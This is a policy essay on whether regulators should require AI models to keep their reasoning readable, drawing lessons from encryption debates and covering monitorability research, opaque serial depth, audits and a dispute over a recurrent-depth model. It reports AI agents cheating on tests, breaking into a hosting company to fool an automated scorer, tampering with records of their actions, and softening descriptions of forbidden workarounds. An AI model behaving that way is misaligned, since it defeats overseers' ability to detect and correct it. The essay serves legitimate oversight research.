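# Should Regulators Require AI Systems to Reason in Readable Form? Lessons from the Encryption Debates

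## Background: readable AI reasoning and access to encrypted messages

Many advanced AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read this text, usually after another AI system has checked it, to catch misbehaviour such as cheating on a task or getting round a safeguard. The text is becoming less reliable, and some researchers and policy specialists now want the law to protect it. A legibility requirement is any legal duty to keep, test, disclose or hand over readable AI reasoning.

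Requiring AI systems to reason in readable form has a loose precedent in the dispute over encrypted communication. Since the 1990s, governments have pressed technology companies to build products that let authorities with legal grounds read private messages, and many cryptographers have advised against it.

### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all leading models use a design called the Transformer, which is a stack of layers. Each layer performs calculations and passes the result to the layer above. The model produces one token at the top of the stack, adds it to the text so far, and runs the whole stack again to produce the next one.

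A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only so many steps in sequence before it has to produce a token. Results from the upper layers can return to the lower ones only as text that the model reads on its next pass. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on a hard enough problem, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. The position paper was written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this use of the chain of thought to writing out the steps of a difficult sum.

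Early models wrote out their steps only when a user prompted them to. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do so at length through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In the purest version, developers reward the answer and don't grade the reasoning, or chain of thought. This matters for oversight because training pushes a model's final answers to look helpful and harmless, but the model gets no direct reward for keeping bad intentions out of an ungraded chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model mainly to protect it from pressure to look presentable. A lesser reason was to hinder distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, which is easier when the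 full reasoning is visible.

So developers have two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The model needs to write to do hard tasks, and it tends to write on easier ones too, out of something like habit. Korbak and colleagues trusted the second reason much less, because a model that can do a task without writing can also do it without leaving evidence. They also left open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

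Chains of thought have been useful in practice. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written that they were about to do so, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading chains of thought as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The best-known case came in July 2026, when several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that the chains of thought were one of the only ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. They worked from reasoning traces, the stored records of what the models had written.

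### Legible, faithful and monitorable

People often confuse three properties of the text. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a faulty program so that it passes its tests. The model does not find the fault. It writes, "I will change the test so that the faulty code passes," and changes the test.

That sentence is legible, meaning a person or a simpler AI system can read and follow it. It is also faithful if it reflects what produced the edit. It makes the model's behaviour monitorable because an overseer looking for cheating can detect it from what they can see.

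The model could instead write, "This test is out of date, so I will tidy it up." This sentence is just as legible, but it is unfaithful if the model changed the test to get the faulty code past it. An overseer who sees only the text may miss the cheating, while one who also sees the altered file may catch it. Monitorability therefore depends on what the overseer can access as well as on what the model writes. Reasoning can also have one of these properties and lack another. A private shorthand could be perfectly faithful but impossible for any reader to understand, and a rambling, incomplete account could contain the one phrase a monitor needs.

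OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a new flagship model, compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks where both models sometimes used a forbidden workaround. Sol tended to describe the workaround as bypassing the constraint, while Astra often described it as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI cautioned that the milder wording was not necessarily deliberate concealment. For a legislator, the intent may matter less than the effect, because both descriptions would satisfy a law that required only legible text.

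### Reasoning that leaves no text

Opaque reasoning is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numbers rather than in text. Researchers also call it latent reasoning or "neuralese". Every model does some of it, because the computation between one token and the next is not written out. Researchers worry about how much of it a design allows.

Recurrent depth is one way to let a model do more computation between one written token and the next. A model with this design, also known as a looped Transformer, passes the same material through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. If a block of ten layers runs four times, the material goes through the equivalent of forty layers. The model can still write a chain of thought. More radical designs feed the numbers from the last layer straight back into the first, so that a "thought" need never become a word.

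Developers are drawn to unreadable reasoning largely for economic reasons. Kahn reports studies in which looped Transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for the savings a developer gives up to keep its model's reasoning readable.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, introduces a measure for comparing how much different model designs can compute without readable output. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest series of dependent computing steps between one readable point and the next. Steps that can run at the same time count as one. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three steps in sequence, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. A huge model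 that does most of its work in parallel can therefore have a modest depth.

For an ordinary Transformer with *L* layers, a text of *T* tokens and internal vectors of *D* numbers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the depth grows no faster than *L*(log *T* + log *D*). Lengthening the text raises this bound only slowly, since the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is only about 17. In a recurrent network, which passes its internal state from token to token, the bound is (*L* + *T*) log *D*, which rises linearly with text length, so a longer text allows a longer unbroken run of opaque steps. They also calculated upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The limits ranged from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

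All of this depends on deciding which points in the computation count as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the research group Redwood Research proposed a rule for this. A point counts if the model learned to produce human-understandable material there, and if the developer has neither added outputs from outside that material nor modified the model to treat its tokens as another type of data. An assessor can apply the rule to a design and a training plan before training begins. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not account for ordinary later training, even where that training makes the text illegible in practice.

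### The dispute over Astra

Korbak and colleagues' 2025 paper had already listed new designs of this sort among the threats to readable reasoning, and asked developers to test for monitorability and publish the results. Its signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who were on opposite sides a year later, as TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes. As late as March 2026, OpenAI described the reasoning of current models as generally easy to monitor.

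On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model and would lead it to reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said the technique was recurrent depth.

Researchers reacted with alarm. Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company might have crossed one of the industry's few red lines. Much of the fear was about what would come next rather than Astra itself. Greenblatt judged from the report that the recurrence was probably limited, but worried that OpenAI would scale it up. Several experts Kahn spoke to expected other companies to copy the technique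 and take it further.

Pachocki replied on X within about four hours, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim explains that GPT-4 could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep should still need to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

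The number reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it great news but urged companies to go no further in this direction. Others doubted that restraint would last. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that if greater depth makes models better, competition will push every developer towards it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributed most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI told reporters that it had not intended the change. Although OpenAI conceded that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, its researchers rejected the separate claim that recurrent depth was the cause, and explained the decline by the model's greater general ability.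 The LessWrong commentary argued that the drop was too large for that explanation alone. Outsiders had little evidence to settle the matter beyond an anonymous source, the company's own tests and one ratio in a post on X.

Three days after the release, Pachocki conceded in his essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring the chain of thought was "progressively diminishing". He wrote that this was happening because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything. He called for widely mandated safety bars for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. These would cover safety as a whole, and he did not ask for a law specifically on readable reasoning.

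In a later study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave more weight to design choices. They found in November that some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought. They also expected models to become harder to monitor as they scale.

### Five kinds of legibility requirement

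"Require readable reasoning" could mean several quite different laws. From lightest to heaviest, they are:

1. **A reporting duty.** The developer tests how readable and monitorable its model's reasoning is and discloses the result. Korbak and colleagues asked for this as a voluntary practice, and TNW notes that companies which sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already send a report on each model's evaluations to the European AI Office.
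2. **A tested minimum.** The model has to reach a set score for monitorability before the developer may release it. OpenAI has adopted a loose version for itself: it will not accept further decline past some limit, which it has not named, unless it finds new ways to demonstrate that a model is safe.
3. **A readable mode for high-stakes uses.** A developer may sell a model that reasons in any form, but a customer who uses it to run a power grid, say, must switch on a setting in which it writes its reasoning out. OpenAI's tests lend the idea some support, since monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer.
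4. **A limit on opaque serial depth.** The law caps how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing readable text. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 shows roughly what such a cap might look like, though he offered it as a description and not as a promise.
5. **A duty to store reasoning traces and give authorities access.** The developer, or whoever runs the model, keeps the traces for a set period and hands them over on a lawful demand.

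The ranking is rough. A strict minimum score could constrain a developer more than a generous cap on depth.

An argument against one kind of requirement often does not apply to another. Storing reasoning traces raises a privacy problem because they can contain whatever a user told the model, whereas an inspector can check a cap on depth against the design without reading anyone's data. A cap could, however, rule out designs that turn out to be safe and efficient, which a duty only to report would not do. A tested minimum gives developers a reason to train for the test, and a model might learn to write reasoning that looks good to the tester. A depth limit is much harder to satisfy that way, but a model could stay under it and still write text that nobody can follow, because the measure that Sheffield and colleagues proposed would not detect this.

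People who favour readable reasoning disagree even about who should get to read it. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers show it to users. They feared that publicity could lead companies, for legal and reputational reasons, to train the chain of thought to look safe, which would make it unreliable as evidence. This concern is a reason against broad disclosure of the reasoning itself, but a much weaker one against publishing a test score.

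### Encryption, keys and exceptional access

Encryption turns a message into characters that look random. The scrambling is controlled by a key, a long secret number, and only someone with the right key can recover the original. If the system is sound, guessing the key is hopeless. A common key length of 128 binary digits allows about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible keys, and a machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Anyone who wants to read the message therefore looks for the key, a flaw in the software, or a readable copy of the message on one of the devices, so much of the political argument has been about who holds the keys.

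Many companies that carry messages can also read them. An ordinary email provider encrypts a message as it travels between the customer's computer and the provider's servers, but it can read what it stores there and can give the contents to the police if a court orders it to. With end-to-end encryption, which Signal and WhatsApp use, only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, normally on their own phones, so the provider cannot read the messages it carries. A court can still order the provider to produce what it does have, which may include records of who wrote to whom and when.

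Exceptional access is any built-in means for authorities to read encrypted data without the user's consent. One form is key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a decryption key for authorised use. The third party may be a government agency, a private company, or two bodies that each hold half the key so that neither can act alone. The best-known attempt at key escrow was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. In another form of exceptional access, the provider adds the authorities to a conversation as a hidden participant, without handing over any keys.

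The two debates are similar because in each the state would require a technology to stay readable to someone other than its user. Engineers have good reasons not to build them that way. End-to-end encryption protects people from thieves and from the provider's own staff, and opaque reasoning may make a model cheaper and more capable. Both debates also raise the practical questions of whether engineers can meet the requirement at all, how much it would weaken security, and what happens when a product comes from a country with other rules.

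Of the possible requirements, a duty to store reasoning traces is the most similar to key escrow. A model that answers a medical question or works through a company's files will write about them in its chain of thought, so an archive of traces would hold a lot of private material that the authorities could access and thieves would want to steal. A reporting duty has little in common with escrow, because the authorities would receive test results rather than anyone's words.

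With the right key, authorities can recover the complete original of an encrypted message, but a chain of thought contains only the part of the reasoning that the model wrote down. An official with complete access to it could still miss whatever produced the answer.

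## The case for requiring readable reasoning by law

People who want the law to protect readable reasoning argue that such reasoning gives overseers evidence they cannot easily get elsewhere, and that competition will push developers to give it up even if most would rather keep it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a study of what developers publish, reports a significant consensus among leading developers and researchers that monitorability is valuable and under threat. They agree much less about whether the law should protect it.

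### The safety argument

The case usually starts from a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, who did not ask for a law. They were mainly concerned with the most dangerous things an AI system might do, such as sabotaging its developer's work or copying itself out of the developer's control. Such acts probably take a lot of planning, and a Transformer has to use its chain of thought for hard problems, so the researchers hoped that the worst misbehaviour would show up in the written reasoning.

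When a monitor flags something suspicious in a model's written reasoning, the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or investigate. Korbak and colleagues also wrote that the reasoning can reveal a goal the developers would disapprove of before the model has done anything wrong. It can also expose a faulty test, for example when a model has memorised the answers or writes that it is probably being evaluated.

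"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that a more advanced model might learn to disguise what it writes, and recommends monitoring as one of several imperfect layers of protection. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of the best-known figures in the field, endorsed the paper.

According to a July 2025 paper, AI systems were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack, even without safeguards. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and investigators could see how much of the planning the agents had written down.

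### What the Hugging Face traces showed

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest public account of how investigators use reasoning traces. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices, where Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them. Over six days they studied about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another.

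OpenAI had assigned the agents ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires a model to break into software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

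Ordinary computer logs can show much of what an intruder did, but the agents' reasoning traces also helped explain why they did it. METR concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that many already believed were impossible. Someone who saw only the break-in might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. One agent, preparing a step that could benefit only the others, reasoned that this would be altruistic. A developer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know this, because an agent that understands a rule and breaks it anyway needs different training from one that does not understand it.

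The traces mattered even more where the record of the agents' actions was false. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had tampered with the record so that it did not show what they had run. METR found only small and obvious trials of this, though it could not rule out subtler cases. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, where they discussed the tampering openly. In the cases METR saw, they wrote that their aim was to fool the automated scorer, and did not mention fooling people.

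METR was unsure why the agents had not altered their reasoning. It raised the possibility that, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, the agents had not learned to account for a scorer reading them. If so, the investigators benefited from a practice that OpenAI follows voluntarily and could abandon. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that opaque reasoning would have "greatly undermined our investigation".

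The investigation also showed how hard it is to use this evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran that model. The AI readers made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. Although the reasoning was fully legible, the investigators learned much of what it contained from these AI readers' reports.

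The investigators also worked on OpenAI's terms. The company set the period under investigation, could redact any non-public information, and let the investigators quote no more than thirty reasoning snippets directly. METR stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those disclosed in the report, and praised its openness. But it also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected its judgement in drafting and editing.

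A law requiring companies to store reasoning traces and give investigators access to them would make such inquiries less dependent on a company's goodwill. That requirement alone would not keep the reasoning readable. The Hugging Face case does not prove that a law is needed to keep it readable, since OpenAI had readable traces without one.

The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that scrutiny must not be sacrificed for greater capability. They open with a series of incidents involving several companies, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. Accountability is a reason to keep reasoning readable even when monitoring has failed to prevent harm, because a victim or a court may still want to know what the agent was trying to do and whether its developer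 could have noticed in time.

### Why developers might give it up anyway

Readable reasoning is useful to developers, but that may not be enough to make them keep it. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why. A developer that switches to opaque reasoning keeps any savings for itself, while its rivals and the public share the added danger. Each developer may switch for fear that a competitor will do so first, even though everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable.

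Delaney and colleagues consider three levels of coordination, the lightest of which is a voluntary agreement between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took a step toward one with its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It recommends that developers publish monitorability results "as appropriate" and, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice. A company could follow both recommendations and still drop readable reasoning once it became expensive.

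The next level is domestic policy. A government could require every sufficiently advanced model to have a monitorable chain of thought, or it could buy only models that meet a set standard. The third level is an international agreement, which might become necessary if national rules drove development abroad or put domestic companies at a disadvantage.

They argue that the level needed depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with what society gains from readable reasoning. When the tax is small, companies may be able to keep a voluntary agreement. A larger tax makes cheating more tempting and strengthens the case for a binding rule.

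Nobody knows how much efficiency AI systems would lose by reasoning in readable form. The team asked an informal sample of technical safety researchers, whose median estimate was that opaque reasoning would be about ten times as efficient by the time AI reaches general human ability, but the answers varied enormously. One member of the team guessed that any coordination would probably fail if the advantage exceeded about three times. The savings Kahn reported for looped Transformers, which are only partly opaque, correspond to an advantage of two to ten times. If the higher estimates are right, a law would be more necessary but also harder to sustain.

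### An illustrative example with two developers

A simple game shows how the size of the advantage changes what is needed. The numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose two developers compete for the same customers. If only one goes opaque, it takes *g* in market share from the other. If both do, neither gains any. Each developer also loses 2 for every developer that goes opaque, because opacity makes serious accidents more likely, and those accidents hurt the whole industry.

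If B stays readable, A gets 0 by staying readable and *g* − 2 by going opaque. If B goes opaque, A gets −*g* − 2 by staying readable and −4 by going opaque. In both cases, going opaque changes A's payoff by *g* − 2, and the same is true for B.

When *g* is below 2, both developers do better by keeping their reasoning readable, and no law is needed. When *g* is 3, the results are:

| | B stays readable | B goes opaque |
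|---|---|---|
| **A stays readable** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A goes opaque** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Each developer gains 1 by switching, whatever the other does. If both switch, each ends up with −4, although both could have had 0.

A law can change this by penalising the switch. At *g* = 3, the expected penalty must exceed 1. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty itself must exceed 4, and if they catch only a tenth, it must exceed 10. A government that cannot check compliance well must therefore threaten very large fines, which courts and voters may not accept.

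A voluntary agreement could also work at *g* = 3 if the developers face the same choice repeatedly and can see what the other has done. Suppose A switches to opaque reasoning and B responds by doing the same permanently. A gains 1 in the first round and loses 4 in every later round, so switching benefits A only if it values each round less than a fifth as much as the one before. The agreement is less likely to hold if A can hide the switch or believes that a short lead will decide the contest. Both are plausible in AI. The public learned of Astra's reported design from an anonymous source, and some developers may expect a brief lead to become permanent once AI systems can improve their successors.

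With the same numbers, a law that binds A but not B leaves A worse off than no law, which explains the interest in an international agreement. B would choose opaque reasoning and get 1, while A would get −5 instead of the −4 it would get without a law.

The example counts only the developers' own losses. If the public bears most of the damage from an accident, a developer might lose only 0.5 for each switch instead of 2, and would then switch to opaque reasoning at any *g* above 0.5. A law may therefore be justified even when the commercial advantage is modest, which is why Delaney and colleagues compare the developer's costs with the benefits to society.

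### Checking that developers comply

Because so much depends on detection, Delaney and colleagues sketch verification measures for all three levels of coordination. They want governments to start building the means of verification now, before deciding whether to adopt a rule.

An inspector who wanted to judge the reasoning itself would need access that ordinary customers often lack. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they are running, Anthropic's interface can return raw chains of thought, but OpenAI gives users only summaries. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its consoles but withholds it from software that connects to the model directly. The survey also notes that a verifier could use a reasoning trace to detect deception, or to establish how a prompt led to an answer, only as far as the trace faithfully reflected the model's reasoning,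 and current evidence does not establish that it does.

A rule about a model's design would avoid some of these difficulties. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is addressed to companies, but its suggestions could also help a regulator. Outside evaluators could check a developer's reported opaque serial depth without seeing the design itself, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. Redwood Research wants these reports to include powerful prototypes used only internally, partly because abandoning a design early is cheaper. A law that applied only at release would take effect after the developer had spent most of the money.

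Europe already has a reporting system that a government could extend. According to TNW, companies' reports to the European AI Office under the EU's code of practice must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples would not guarantee readable reasoning, because even a fully opaque model has inputs and outputs.

### Who wants a law and who wants an industry commitment

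The reports about Astra in September 2026 led several prominent researchers to call for common standards, but most asked companies to act. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Pachocki to help set up an "industrywide monitorability standard", which he thought would take careful technical specifications as well as political will. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 position paper and was then at OpenAI, wanted the leading developers to commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at the largest scale. Jasmine Wang, who co-wrote the paper, called for "a multilab commitment/standard to avoid neuralese".

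Steven Adler wrote that it was well past time to collectively rule out the most dangerous forms of training and to have real standards for what is safe. He did not say whether governments should enforce them. Micah Carroll, who works on safety at OpenAI, wanted developers to agree on bounds for monitorability, since nobody benefits from very capable models that can do serious harm unnoticed.

Pachocki went further, proposing mandatory safety bars in *An Alien Mind*. He argues that developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so he considers being able to test a model's alignment arguably more important than the methods used to align it. OpenAI's "primary bet" for testing alignment has been chain-of-thought monitoring, which he admits is becoming less reliable. He concludes that developers should scale their systems only as far as their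 confidence in safety allows, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

His proposed bars would build on companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Until those bars exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. He also sees a strong reason to keep building more capable models, since defenders will need them against attacks by other AI systems.

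A law along these lines could protect readable reasoning without requiring it. A developer whose model had become hard to monitor would have to find other convincing evidence of safety or wait before going further. Readable reasoning would then have commercial value because it would help developers get permission to proceed. Pachocki leaves room for alternatives and hopes to combine chains of thought with monitors that read a model's internal numbers.

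Of these six people, only Pachocki clearly asked for a legal requirement. Delaney and colleagues come closest to proposing a law on readable reasoning itself, with a domestic option that their report presents as one of several possibilities.

Some researchers are cautious about going further because a law might protect the wrong thing. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that most policy interventions in this area have "complex trade-offs". In the position paper, for example, Korbak and colleagues noted that training a model's reasoning directly can make the text less honest, but thought it plausible that some versions of this training would make models substantially safer. They warned that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their current form could rule out such methods. This concern is greater for a statute, because a company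 can revise its own policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law.

### Protecting a technique that may not last

Even people who value chain-of-thought monitoring often expect it to stop working eventually. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that it is too fragile to build a safety strategy on. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is not a good reason to break something early if it is useful in the meantime and nobody has a long-term replacement. When Achiam insisted that the technique was fundamentally unsound, Shavit pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far developers can rely on it.

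Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought the best current tool for both safety and interpretability, and thought losing it would be a major tragedy. He was answering people who think chains of thought are already useless, or that interpretability research, which tries to understand a model from its internal workings, will make them unnecessary. Greenblatt doubted that strong interpretability methods would be working within a year. Nanda was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he feared a gradual slide towards designs with many more loops.

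Shavit and Nanda argue convincingly against abandoning the technique, but their replies support a law less directly, because a law can take years to pass and may stay in force after its purpose has gone. A legislature could address this by setting an expiry date or by letting a regulator accept a better method when one appears. The position paper includes a similar condition in its advice, recommending that developers publish monitorability scores unless the tests turn out to have no safety value.

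There is also some evidence that developers could slow or partly reverse the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026) report in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that an extra stage of training improved monitorability in models that had lost some of it. If such training works in the largest models, a temporary rule could do more than postpone the loss.

Temporary protection could also create a danger, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy team warned when publishing its report. If developers kept to readable designs for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they might rush to apply all the computing power they had built up to designs that had been off limits. AI could suddenly become much more capable just as overseers lost the ability to read its reasoning. On the other hand, those years would give researchers models they could study more easily and use for safety work. One team member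 was undecided about which consideration was stronger but guessed that readable reasoning was worth trying to preserve. A legislature that chose an expiry date could reduce the danger by phasing in the restricted designs.

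## The case for disclosure and audits instead

Some people who worry about unreadable reasoning want a lighter law, because one that fixed how models must reason could become outdated. This lighter law would require developers to disclose how readable their models' reasoning is and to let independent experts check those disclosures, but developers could still choose their own designs and training methods.

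### The comparison with audited accounts

Dean Ball, a co-author of the White House's AI Action Plan, made this argument during the dispute over Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes remarks in which Ball called the claim that OpenAI was "doing neuralese" false and complained that people were arguing over technical questions with "almost no ground-truth information". It was as if investors had to settle a listed company's earnings by arguing on social media, without audited financial statements. Ball wanted legislation that would have independent experts scrutinise developers' architectural decisions and report candidly to the government and the public.

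A company's auditor checks whether its accounts are accurate but does not tell it what to sell or how much to borrow. Investors, lenders and regulators decide how to respond to the audit. Under a similar system for AI, OpenAI could still have used recurrent depth in Astra, but the public would have had verified information about how much it mattered.

Ball had a stake in the question. His job at OpenAI was due to start on 6 July, two months before the dispute, according to FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) describes the work as shaping the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. An audit law would let OpenAI keep a design that a strict limit on opaque serial depth might forbid.

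Brundage (2026) and several co-authors had argued for auditing the most advanced AI developers in January, before OpenAI took up the idea. They wrote that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI faces less rigorous checks than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Two accountants who apply the same rules to the same company should arrive at roughly the same profit, but there are no agreed rules for measuring monitorability. There are also far fewer people qualified to audit AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, agreed with Ball but thought auditors would need deep and continuing access, and possibly large computing budgets. According to the LessWrong commentary, the US government probably has no body able to do the work, so companies would have to act voluntarily in the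 meantime.

Astra's release gave a small example of outside checking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model, and OpenAI included the results in its system card. The technology site The Stack reports that the institute found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of earlier models, which supported OpenAI's own account. But the institute had little time and could not finish testing how well overseers could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. It also warned that one striking result might be inflated because the model could have seen the test material in training. An accountant who could not finish the work would normally decline to approve the accounts, but OpenAI released Astra with the gaps noted.

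### What developers would disclose

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes what these disclosures should contain. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest circulated a first version in July 2026, asking for outside access to chains of thought and for four indicators: naturalness, faithfulness, detection and uplift. Davies and Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy updated it in November. They now count access as a fifth indicator and include details of the model's architecture under it, because a looped model can keep writing a chain of thought while needing it less.

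Each indicator matches a condition that monitoring depends on. The model must need its chain of thought, and the text must be readable and reflect the computation behind the answer. A monitor must then catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must help it do so. If one condition fails, meeting the later ones is much less useful.

For the access indicator, developers would give qualified outsiders the raw reasoning traces and enough information about the design to judge whether the model needs to write out its reasoning. Those outsiders could be government bodies, accredited researchers, verification organisations or outside evaluators working inside the company. Without the traces, outsiders could not repeat the other four measurements. Davies and Bearman do not ask developers to publish the traces, since rivals could use them for distillation and they sometimes contain dangerous information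 that the final answer leaves out.

Some developers already share this material on limited terms. Companies in a METR pilot study gave METR raw chains of thought from their internal models. Google DeepMind says it may grant similar access for a specific purpose. Anthropic says it would "generally seek" to share architectural information highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks.

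Naturalness measures how easily a person with the same language skills as the user could follow a model's reasoning unaided. Researchers would calibrate a language model against human ratings, then have it grade each chain of thought from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Illegible reasoning is already a practical problem. In an October report on misaligned agents, OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside the agents' original reasoning.

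Evaluators need several tests of faithfulness because a chain of thought can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. Evaluators can look for this by giving the model a cue that changes its answer and checking whether the chain of thought mentions the cue. The extra computation that writing allows may also help a model perform better even if the words mean little, or its choice of words may carry information an ordinary reader would miss. Evaluators look for these problems by altering or paraphrasing the text and seeing whether performance changes. Davies and Bearman want developers to report a set of scores from before and after the later stages of training, so readers can see whether that training made the text less faithful.

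Detection is measured by the share of harmful acts that get past the monitor in standard tests. Uplift is how much better a monitor does when it reads the chain of thought as well as watching the model's actions. Suppose evaluators stage 100 acts of sabotage. A monitor that sees only actions catches 70, and one that also reads the reasoning catches 90. The second monitor misses 10%, and the uplift is 20 percentage points.

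If uplift falls to 5 points, the chain of thought may have become less informative, so that the second monitor catches only 75. Or the action-only monitor may have improved and now catches 85, in which case overseers have lost nothing. A reader needs both monitors' catch rates to tell which happened. The false alarm rate matters too, because a monitor could catch every case by flagging everything.

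A monitor can even perform worse when it reads a model's reasoning, because the model may argue persuasively that its actions are permissible. Davies and Bearman therefore want the uplift tests to include such biased reasoning, and want developers to report any reductions in detection as well as gains.

### What the leading developers already report

Davies and Bearman chose their indicators from 21 candidates, scoring each from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how easily an outsider could verify the result without trusting the developer. They then checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. The table combines the verification scores with the audit results.

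| Indicator | Ease of outside verification (out of 5) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | 5 for access, 3 for architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | 4 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | 4 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection | 3 | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift | 2 | Full | Full | Full |

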